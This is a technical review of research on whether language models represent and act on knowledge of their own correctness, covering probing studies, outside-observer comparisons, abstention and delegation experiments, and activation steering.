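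Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from the unaltered hidden states which group a case belonged to. Its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.93 in the three models whose results they highlight, and they describe this as the model's "self-awareness" of the two routes. But the classifier is another probe, so the third premise applies to it too. Since the groups differ in fame and accuracy, it could succeed by detecting whether the subject is famous.

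A probe for wrong answers can use the relation between an answer and a question, as in "Columbia is the capital of South Carolina". It can also use evidence within the answer, for example if the answer goes on to describe Columbia as the home of the State House. Neither requires a representation of the model itself. The study suggests that a probe can combine at least these two kinds of content, which makes the ordinary-content account more specific.

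### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

In most of these studies, a probe could predict correctness from differences between questions, such as their topic, type and difficulty. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) removes these effects by comparing different answers to the same question. It tests whether models encode facts that they don't express.

They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

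K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

The value of K depends on how one scores the answers. The researchers used three scores based on the model's output probabilities: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). They compared these with a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer. If the probe gives a higher K than all three scores, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

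One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Of six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are right and the other four are wrong, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the probability of producing the answer ranks the right one higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight.

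Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if the model hadn't produced it. The probe gave the highest K for every model and every kind of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than the K of the best other score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% higher for Gemma.

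For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This fell to 7.2% on a stricter test, which also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly at temperature zero. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy to 23.7%, and accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

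Even if the probe learned to recognise answers that the model was likely to give, that can't explain the 9%. The probe could have learned this because the right answers in its training data were the model's most likely answers, while the wrong ones were random draws at a high temperature. But it would then have given low scores to answers that the model never produced.

Other features of the answers might explain some of the probe's accuracy. A real author's name may look more plausible than the wrong names a model invents, and the probe could score it higher without linking it to the particular book. One could check this by testing whether the probe scores a book's author above an equally famous author who didn't write it.

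Even at face value, the result is about first-order content, since ranking "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" shows that the hidden state contains information about a bus. Gekhman and colleagues also advise care with simpler tests of truth, because a probe can learn to classify single statements as right or wrong by detecting uncertainty. One can tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

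### Replies from causal and behavioural evidence

The argument is about what probes can show, so the natural reply is an experiment that does more than train a probe. Kumaran and colleagues copied Gemma's post-answer state from one question to another, and this moved Gemma's confidence rating towards the rating for the question the state came from.

This reply partly succeeds because it rules out one possibility consistent with the argument, that the probe has found a direction the rest of the model ignores. But the argument is also consistent with the model using ordinary content, and the copied state might mean only that the subject is obscure. A better experiment would swap states only between questions of the same type about equally famous people. If the ratings still changed, fame could not be the reason, though the state might still mean "this answer doesn't fit the question".

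Another reply uses only wrong answers. A signal that only separated right answers from wrong ones could not distinguish one wrong answer from another. Yet the post-answer probe of Kumaran and colleagues predicted very well which wrong answers Gemma would reject. It also predicted which wrong answers Gemma would change, but only slightly better than Gemma's other outputs did (an AUROC of 0.921 against 0.901).

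This shows that the signal follows Gemma's own judgement and not just facts that correlate with accuracy. However, a state can predict what a system will do without representing it. The float in a toilet cistern predicts when the valve will close because it causes the valve to close, but if it represents anything, it represents the water level. Similarly, a state that means "1972 doesn't fit" would predict that Gemma will reject 1972. Wrong answers also differ in how famous their subjects are and how plausible they look, and Gemma may use these features to reach its verdict.

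The probe also weakly predicts which mistakes Gemma can correct, perhaps because the hidden state already favours the right answer. Gekhman's results make this explanation more plausible by showing that a probe can rank a right answer first from the hidden state even when the model never produces that answer.

### When a system uses content to judge itself

According to the last reply, the signals begin as ordinary content but can come to represent the model itself through how they are used. On this view, if later layers use the state that marks a name as unfamiliar to produce "I don't know", that state comes to represent the model's own ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues showed that chat-trained models do use such a state in this way, since removing the unknown-entity direction from Gemma sharply reduced its refusals.

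But using a state for a second purpose doesn't automatically give it a second content, and the two readings may differ only in when they count the state as mistaken. In Cheang's refusal-trained Llama, for example, training linked weak recall to refusal, and the researchers wanted the model to refuse when it would otherwise be wrong. If the state now means "this model will get this wrong", it is mistaken about most associated errors and about the right answers that the model now refuses. If it still means "there is little information here about this person", it may be correct in all these cases. The training doesn't settle which reading is right, because weak recall and wrong answers always occurred together in its examples.

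This reply shows that ordinary content could become self-directed through use, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it has. Better evidence would be a signal that had the same effect on the model's behaviour in very different cases. For example, one internal state might lead the model to decline when it is given an unfamiliar name, a long multiplication or a question about undisclosed information. These have little in common except that the model is likely to fail on all of them, so no single topic or kind of familiarity would explain the signal.

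The trivia probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues comes closest to detecting correctness separately from ordinary content. It also predicted success on simple arithmetic, where nobody's fame is relevant, although it was nearly useless on word problems. The probe might still reflect how unusual a question is, since long multiplications are rarer in training text than short ones. Nobody has shown that the models use the direction it reads. Even a signal that worked for every kind of question might represent only how hard questions are for models in general. Ruling that out would require comparing the signal with a different model's record of right and wrong answers.

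## Whether a model knows more about its accuracy than an outside observer

A probe that predicts Mistral's errors could be detecting something about Mistral or something about the questions. One way to find out is to train a second predictor on the same questions and the same record of right and wrong answers, but without access to Mistral's hidden states. This might be a classifier that uses only the text, or a probe on a different model's states. If it predicts Mistral's errors as well as the original probe does, the original probe is probably detecting something about the questions.

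The result depends on which outside observer the model is compared with. An observer with a copy of Mistral could compute all of its hidden states, so information is privileged only relative to observers without the model's weights. A weak observer can also make a model look privileged when it isn't. For example, a classifier that doesn't know who Charles Darwin was can't tell that a question about his birth year is easy.

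### What the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a deliberately weak outside observer, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters that received only the question. They trained a classifier on the encoder's output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 across six sets of questions. The encoder is too small to store many facts, so the classifier was probably relying on the type of question.

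The researchers describe three such shortcuts. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so the subject predicts whether it answers correctly. A question with two possible answers is easier to guess than an open one. Some answer keys are incomplete. If a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn which kinds of question tend to have incomplete keys.

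The researchers estimated how much of a probe's success is specific to the model by subtracting the encoder's AUROC from the probe's. On ParaRel, a set of simple fact questions, the probe reached 0.888 and the encoder 0.826, a difference of 0.061. When the test questions were about subjects missing from the training data, the probe fell to 0.703 and the encoder to 0.576, a difference of 0.128. Across all the datasets from which the researchers had removed some shortcuts, the difference ranged from 0.067 to 0.178.

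That remainder probably overstates what is specific to Llama. AUROCs aren't additive, so the difference between two of them doesn't measure the contribution of one source. The remainder also includes the contribution of information that any large model has but the encoder lacks, such as which people are famous.

Seo and colleagues also tried a much simpler signal. They told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities for the first token of the answer. This average did far worse than the probe on the original ParaRel questions (0.692 against 0.888) but slightly better on new subjects (0.731 against 0.703). Much of the probe's advantage had come from the subjects it was trained on.

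### One predictor for many models

Another large model is a stronger outside observer. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When the predictors saw only the question, neither model had a clear advantage in predicting itself. Llama correctly predicted its own success or failure 77.6% of the time, and Qwen correctly predicted Llama's 78.2% of the time.

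We can learn little from these percentages, however. Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and Qwen 83.5%, so a predictor that always predicted "right" would have done about as well or better. A small advantage for self-prediction could easily have gone unnoticed.

When the predictors also saw the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers.

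They then trained a single predictor, based on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. Its AUROC averaged 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on one model each. It was also better at judging Qwen3-8B's answers than a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (0.867 against 0.835). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the shared predictor saw eight times as many examples as each of the others. But the shared predictor also did better on Phi-3-mini, whose record it wasn't trained on, than a predictor trained on that record (0.876 against 0.853).

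In a version of the shared predictor that used only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of the predictor's skill therefore seems to come from judging whether an answer is right, along with some knowledge of which questions models in general find hard. This is good evidence that a predictor can judge an answer reliably without being the model that wrote it. It is weaker evidence about what a model's states contain before it answers, because most of these predictors read the finished response.

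### Questions that two models answer differently

Two models often succeed and fail on the same questions. A probe on Llama's states could therefore predict Qwen's errors by detecting whether Llama itself will succeed, and comparing it with a probe on Qwen's own states could miss private information that Qwen has. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) tests for such information.

They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They then trained outside probes to predict the same model's success from the hidden states of the other two models, and from those of an embedding model, which converts text into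 lists of numbers and doesn't answer questions. Their measure is the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers.

Across all the questions, only Gemma had an advantage in predicting its own accuracy, and only on factual questions. Gemma's states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' accuracy, so its advantage probably reflects better representations of questions in general.

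The two models were both right or both wrong on 72% of the MATH questions and 77% to 83% of the others. The researchers then scored the same probes, without retraining them, on only the questions where one model was right and the other was wrong. The table gives the advantage of a model's own probe on all the questions and on this subset.

| Model | Scored on | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
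|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | All questions | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.021 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Gemma | Disagreements | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Llama | All questions | 0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| Llama | Disagreements | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 | 0.012 |
| Qwen | All questions | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
| Qwen | Disagreements | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

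On the disagreements, all nine advantages for factual questions were statistically significant, but none for mathematics were. The significant advantages ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. Small neural network probes showed the same pattern. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, also had a significant advantage on disagreements in TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but not in Mintaka.

The model's advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onwards, as one would expect if it came from recalling the fact. Mathematics may have nothing comparable to find, because the model hasn't yet written any of its working at the end of the problem statement.

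These advantages are small, and every probe scored close to chance. Ashuach and colleagues also report each advantage as a percentage of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score, from which the scores can be calculated. On TriviaQA disagreements, Gemma's advantage of 0.034 is 6.8% of that gap, so the best outside probe had an AUROC of about 0.50 and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. Across the nine cases, the model's own probe scored between about 0.50 and 0.57. The averages include early layers, which contain little relevant information. In a separate analysis of the best layers, the largest advantage was 0.081.

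Much of what the probes detect also seems to be familiarity. When each question was reduced to its names and nouns ("This text discusses..."), probes on the resulting states kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual questions.

#### Whether the test handicaps the outside probe

Scoring only the questions on which two models disagree puts the outside probe at a disadvantage by construction. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, A alone is right on 10 and B alone is right on 10. A probe on B's states that perfectly detects whether B will be right, and nothing else, predicts whether A will be right with an AUROC of about 0.79 on all 100 questions. On the 20 disagreements its AUROC is 0, because A is right exactly when B is wrong.

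The restriction therefore turns the help that the outside probe got from B's success into a source of error. A probe trained only on disagreements could learn to reverse B's signal, so Ashuach and colleagues trained on all the questions. This keeps the outside probe from learning the reversal, but B's success still misleads it.

They also consider the objection that the questions with disagreement are simply harder. They reply that greater difficulty should lower all the scores similarly, whereas the outside probes' scores fell more than those of the models' own probes. But a reversed signal would also make the outside probes' scores fall more, so the reply doesn't remove the concern.

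The handicap could arise only if B's states carried information about B in particular, because probes that read the same public features of the question equally well would show no gap on the disagreements. Each of the three models serves as both A and B, so the result is reasonable evidence that their states contain some model-specific information about factual recall. The comparison with the embedding model supports this, since that model gives no correct answers of its own that could bias a probe, although it may just be worse at representing questions.

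The size of the gap is harder to interpret. It combines the benefit of A's information with the harm done by B's, so it doesn't measure how much an observer of A is missing. On the full set, another model's states would have predicted Llama's or Qwen's errors at least as well as the model's own states.

A fairer test would give one probe B's states and another the states of both A and B, then compare the two probes on all the questions. If the second probe did better, the improvement would have to come from something in A's states that the probe couldn't get from B's.

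### Reading what the model writes

An observer may also be able to read a model's reasoning as the model writes it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests such an observer on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model solved logic puzzles in which it had to decide from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The researcher took the first 48 tokens of each answer, kept the answers in which the model had not yet stated a conclusion, and compared several ways of predicting whether they would be correct.

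| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.758 |
| Log-probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Word-frequency classifier, reading the text | 0.641 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, reading the text | 0.552 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa, reading the text | 0.770 |

A probe on the hidden states predicted correctness clearly better than the log-probabilities and the simpler text classifiers did, but only about as well as DeBERTa, a language model trained here to classify the same text. The tie is fragile, since only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong. When the researcher relabelled the answers by their first stated conclusion instead of their last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777.

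Difficulty explains part of the probe's success. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, the log-probabilities and six simple facts about each puzzle, such as its length and number of rules, together gave an AUROC of 0.681. The probe alone gave 0.683. Combining all of these predictors gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for that improvement just includes zero.

To hold difficulty fixed, the researcher compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the log-probabilities and puzzle facts, so its scores reflected more than puzzle difficulty. But the word-frequency classifier reached 75% and DeBERTa 72%, so the information was also available from the text alone, without the hidden states.

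In a later check, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one in most pairs. The probe was correct on 76% of those pairs and 52% of the others. The wording of a wrong answer's first 48 tokens may therefore show signs of haste that a trained reader can detect, and this may be what the readers had noticed.

These results may not generalize widely. On school mathematics problems, the probe chose the right answer in 53% of pairs for one version of the model and 57% for another. Both figures are consistent with guessing, but the samples were too small to rule out a real effect.

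### Confidence that twenty models share

The studies above predict a model's success from its states or its text. Another method is to ask models directly and check whether each model's answers contain information specific to that model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models from seven developers for a yes or no on whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks.

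Ordinary correlations can hide agreement between yes-or-no answers. Suppose two models rank questions in the same order of difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest 90% and the other to the easiest 30%. The correlation between their answers is only about 0.22. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which treats each answer as a continuous signal with a cut-off and estimates the correlation between the underlying signals. The tetrachoric correlation in this example is 1.

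A factor analysis of these correlations found that a single factor explained about 55% of the variance in confidence on SQuAD, which was used without its passages as a set of general-knowledge questions. The models largely agreed about which questions were hard, and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The pattern was weaker on two other benchmarks, which covered academic knowledge and law. The mathematics and coding benchmarks violated the method's assumptions, so their factors mean little.

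A model that knows its own abilities should do better than another model on the questions where only it expects to succeed. Moran and Whiting tested this for every pair of models with Kendall's τ, which is 0 if there is no relationship and 1 if it is perfect. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and the relationship disappeared among models with similar overall accuracy. A difference in overall accuracy can produce a positive τ on its own. For example, if a weak model always predicts that it will fail and a strong model always predicts that it will succeed, their predictions will usually be right about which model does better.

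MATH was the exception, with an average τ of 0.072, because models trained to reason often solved the problem when asked whether they could. The signal appeared only in comparisons between models trained to reason and models that were not. A model that solves a problem first has good grounds for saying that it can, but it has checked by trying rather than estimated its own ability.

Pooling the models' judgements usually worked better than asking the model concerned. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the share of the 20 models that said yes predicted Haiku's success with an AUROC of 0.750, against 0.622 for 20 repeated judgements by Haiku itself. The pooled figure was higher in six of seven comparisons and almost equal in the other. This doesn't prove that Haiku's judgement contains no unique information, because averaging over different models also removes their individual mistakes. Testing that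 would require checking whether adding Haiku's judgement to the pooled one improves the prediction.

The models' shared confidence suggests that they have mostly learned which questions are hard for systems like them, or for anyone. This is sensible, because they also tend to succeed on the same questions. But the shared signal is weakest on questions where the models differ, which is where self-knowledge would matter most. On SQuAD, the main factor in confidence had a correlation of 0.59 with the main factor in performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

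The study covers only models' stated judgments. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that stated confidence usually omits information that a probe can read, so a private signal could exist without affecting a model's yes-or-no verdict. Moran and Whiting found a similar loss on three of the six benchmarks, where a simple classifier that looked for words such as "maybe" and "stuck" in a model's reasoning about its confidence predicted success better than the model's own verdict. An outside reader could therefore find information in the reasoning that the verdict left out.

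### Privileged information that is not about the model

Even if the advantage on factual questions survives a fairer test, and Gemma's states contain information about its success that no outsider can learn from the question, that wouldn't show that any of those states represent Gemma. For example, the probability of the top token is also hidden from outsiders, but it need not be about the model.

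Recalled facts could work the same way. If Gemma has learned Yokozuna's birth year and Llama hasn't, then Gemma's state at the end of the question will favour 1966, while Llama's won't strongly favour any year. A probe on Gemma's state can detect this difference. For the purposes of the test, the information is private to Gemma, but it is still just the fact that Yokozuna was born in 1966. The advantage grows after the first ten or fifteen layers, which fits this explanation well.

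Ashuach and colleagues define privileged knowledge as model-specific internal states that predict correctness, and give successful memory retrieval as an example. By this definition, a model's strong preference for one answer counts as privileged knowledge about correctness, even if none of its states represents correctness. The definition works for studying what probes can read, but the word "knowledge" suggests more than the experiment tests.

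Seo and colleagues took a single number from Llama's output, the probability of the first answer token, which could help test the simpler explanation that a model's private information is just how strongly it favours an answer. That explanation is probably right if this probability already accounts for the model's advantage on the questions where models disagree. If the advantage remained after controlling for this probability and for how much the model's sampled answers vary, something else in the model's state would have to explain it, such as a trace of a second candidate answer or an estimate of the model's own reliability.

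## Whether models use their uncertainty signals

A probe that predicts Gemma's errors is weak evidence that Gemma monitors itself if nothing in Gemma responds to the signal the probe reads. Similarly, a mechanic can hear that a bearing is about to fail even though the engine doesn't monitor its bearings.

A model comes closer to monitoring itself if its uncertainty signals change what it does. Gemma 2 does something like this with names, since features that signal an unknown entity cause it to refuse to answer. To apply the difficulty and intervention tests to confidence, researchers have adapted the opt-out task from animal psychology, in which an animal may decline a difficult trial.

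### Answering or abstaining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (correct), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. Each model first answered every question. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability of the option it chose, after rescaling the logits so that confidence matched accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

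GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. In the second round, it abstained on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its first-round confidence predicted its abstentions much better than question difficulty did, measured by GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs with the options shuffled. Confidence also predicted abstentions better than features of the question's text did. When the researchers combined all these predictors, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other.

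The controls for the text were weak because they came from a small encoder and kept only 23% of the variation in its output. A harder test would be to check whether another model's confidence predicts GPT-4o's abstentions equally well.

The instructions also allow a simpler explanation. They warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and told the model to choose 5 if it saw no clearly correct answer. A model can do this by judging the options, without judging itself. Suppose the token "5" always has a logit of 2. If the four answers have logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the model answers, and its first-round confidence would have been 0.95. If they have logits of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, it abstains, and its first-round confidence would have been 0.39. The model would abstain more often when its confidence was low simply because "5" competes with the other options.

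#### Steering Gemma's abstentions

The researchers steered Gemma to test whether confidence causes abstention. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 where its best answer was much more probable than abstaining and 25 where the margin was small. They took the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at the last prompt token as a steering direction, and added or subtracted it on 500 other questions. The added vector was at most 6% as long as the hidden state.

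Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Gemma's internal state at those layers therefore affects whether it abstains.

It is less clear that the direction represents confidence. The two groups of questions differed in both the probability of the best answer (0.64 against 0.29) and the probability of abstaining (0.12 against 0.27). The direction may partly represent a tendency to choose 5, the option to abstain. Steering along it would then change how often Gemma abstains without changing any estimate of its chances of being right.

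The researchers tried to settle this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through some intermediate quantity. They found that 67% of the effect passed through a shift in probability between abstaining and the best answer, and 26% through a change in how confidence relates to abstention. But the quantity behind the 67% is the change in

margin = p(best answer) − p(abstain)

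and at temperature zero Gemma abstains exactly when this margin is negative. Any intervention that changes Gemma's decision must change the margin, so a direction that meant only "choose 5" should give a similar result.

The researchers took the direction from the second round because they wanted the state that was active during the decision. Taking it from the first round, when Gemma had no option to abstain, and applying it in the second would be a cleaner experiment.

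#### A second measure of confidence

In a separate prompt, the models also rated their first-round answers with phrases such as "Likely". These ratings predicted correctness less well than the probabilities did. Yet in all four models, the ratings and probabilities together predicted abstention better than either did alone. The researchers therefore think abstention depends on more than the strength of the evidence for an answer, although they accept that this doesn't establish second-order confidence.

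The ratings and the probabilities would each improve the prediction even if they were noisy measurements of a single quantity. Two inaccurate thermometers in a room, for example, would each help predict when the heating will come on, even though the heating responds to one temperature. The ratings and the probabilities had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4, which could mean that they measure different things or that both are noisy.

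Probes on Gemma's state just before its first-round answer could predict both confidence measures. The state predicted correctness only modestly (AUROC 0.59), and any information it held about correctness beyond those measures didn't help predict abstention. Gemma's abstentions seem to follow how strongly it favours an answer, so it would rarely abstain when it strongly favours a wrong one.

#### Following an instructed threshold

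In the last experiment, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold that ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose and as its first-round confidence fell, and the two effects were about equally strong. But it didn't apply the rule literally. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%.

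The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's hidden states presumably contained information about its confidence under every wording, but only some wordings led it to use that information.

### How much there is to gain

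Acting on its confidence helps a model only if that confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This sensitivity is different from accuracy. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured both in four openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. The paper measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

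Cacioli scored sensitivity as the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

(H(correct) − H(correct, given confidence)) / H(correct)

Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 50 wrong, and has high confidence in 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Ignoring confidence, the entropy of correctness is 1 bit. Among the high-confidence answers 80% are right, and among the others 20% are, so the entropy within each group is 0.72 bits. The score is the difference, 0.28 bits. A model with the same confidence in every answer would score 0, however accurate it was.

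The table gives the results for trivia questions at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity score | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 |

Confidence was most informative in the least accurate model and least informative in the most accurate one. This isn't a general rule, since the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity was zero on a second set of questions. Cacioli has withdrawn the claim, made in earlier versions of the paper, that the relationship was perfectly inverse. The automatic marking had missed right answers inside longer sentences and had understated Mistral's accuracy by 13 points. Some marking errors remain, so small differences between the models may not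 be real.

When Cacioli kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base Llama and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 2. The experiment doesn't show whether the models could have made this selection themselves.

When GPT-4o itself chose which questions to answer in the abstention study, its accuracy improved much less. It declined more than half of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, only 5.4 points higher than before. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the questions used for rescaling. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, the most confident 43% of its answers should then be about 94% right. The AUROC of 0.90 may be too high, since the same paper gives two very different figures for Gemma, 0.81 and 0.62. But even an AUROC of 0.70 would imply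 an accuracy of about 79%.

Someone using GPT-4o's probabilities could therefore probably have chosen which questions to decline much better than GPT-4o did. The prompt may explain part of the gap, because it encouraged GPT-4o to look for questions with no correct option.

### Handing a question to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, also borrowed from research on animals and judged models by their choices instead of their stated confidence. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or hands it to a teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible as a team. The prompt includes 50 earlier questions that show how often the teammate is right. Ackerman had already tested which questions each model could answer, so he could check whether it kept those and handed over the others.

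A model could do fairly well by handing over questions that look hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for the subject, the type of answer or a human rating of difficulty, the question's length and its share of non-alphabetic characters. The partial correlation between getting a question right earlier and choosing to answer it, which is the correlation that remains after removing what the controls predict, was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. If a model gets half the questions right and keeps half of them, a correlation of 0.3 means that it keeps 65% of those it would get right and 35% of those it would get wrong.

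Correctness is an imperfect measure of confidence because a model can guess right. For models that reveal their token probabilities, Ackerman also used the entropy of their earlier answers to multiple-choice questions. He had these models estimate how many college-educated people would know each answer as well. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. This is the study's best evidence because it suggests that delegation follows the model's own uncertainty and not only how hard the question seems for people in general.

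Competition between listed options can't explain all of it, because some models also chose well on short-answer questions, and Ackerman found no significant difference between the two formats.

But the models often relied at least as much on a question's general difficulty as on their own uncertainty, and they often misjudged that difficulty. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy, so they should have led the model to answer. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at these.

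Only the team led by Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than both of its members were alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Most other teams did substantially worse than their better member would have done alone. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an earlier report on these experiments, attributes this partly to Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegating too often and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegating too rarely. The same general pattern appeared when the models had no teammate and could pass instead of answering. A model's choices can therefore follow its confidence and still be poor, because it answers too often or too rarely.

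Ackerman tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025. Newer models tended to do better, though neither of these two did especially well. The behavioural evidence therefore covers large commercial models, but most of the evidence about hidden states comes from smaller open models, because normally only a commercial model's developer can record its activations.

#### Avoiding an answer that the model can't see

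Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has already answered, with the answer blanked out. The prompt states that this answer was wrong and asks for a different one, so the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid that. In a comparison prompt, the earlier answer had been lost. Many recent models changed their answers more often when the prompt described them as wrong, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible increase.

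Ackerman considered three ways a model might change its answer without anticipating its first one: choosing at random, choosing an implausible option, or adding noise to its choice. Random choice would not explain why, on questions the models had first got wrong, their new answers were right more often than chance. Rather than choosing implausible options, the models that revealed their probabilities mostly switched to the option that had been second most probable. GPT-4o did so in 73% of its changes on factual questions and 44% on science questions, where a random choice among the other three options would give 33%. Adding noise should raise the entropy. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 passed all three checks on both sets of questions.

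A fourth possibility is that being told an answer was wrong is evidence that the most plausible option is a trap, whoever chose it. A model that lowered the probability of its leading option for this reason would switch to its second choice without predicting anything about itself. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that some other system's answer was wrong. The models also changed their answers more often when their first answer had been uncertain. If they were predicting their own answers, they should have changed the firm ones most often, because those are the easiest to predict.

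### Reporting and shifting internal states

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, tested whether models can monitor and control their own hidden states. They adapted neurofeedback, in which a person sees a live measurement of their brain activity and tries to change it. The researchers chose a direction in the hidden states of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and measured how far the state for each sentence extended along it. A prompt then listed up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 1 if this value was high or 0 if it was low. The model had to label a new sentence, write a sentence to match a label, or shift its hidden state towards a label while processing a sentence chosen by the researchers.

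Llama 3.1 8B labelled new sentences better as the number of examples grew. It did best for a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and it did better for directions along which its activations varied a lot than for those along which they varied little. An ideal observer of the activations would still have done much better. When the models wrote their own sentences, their activations moved in the requested direction, but the shift was much smaller when the sentence was supplied. The control was also imprecise, since for the directions with the most variation, prompts aimed at one direction usually moved the activations along it less than prompts aimed at other directions did.

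The labelling results don't show that the models detected their own states. Each sentence determines the state it produces in the model, so a model could learn from the sentences alone that a label goes with immoral behaviour. Li and colleagues don't claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. They also didn't test a direction for uncertainty, though the same method would work with a direction from a correctness probe.

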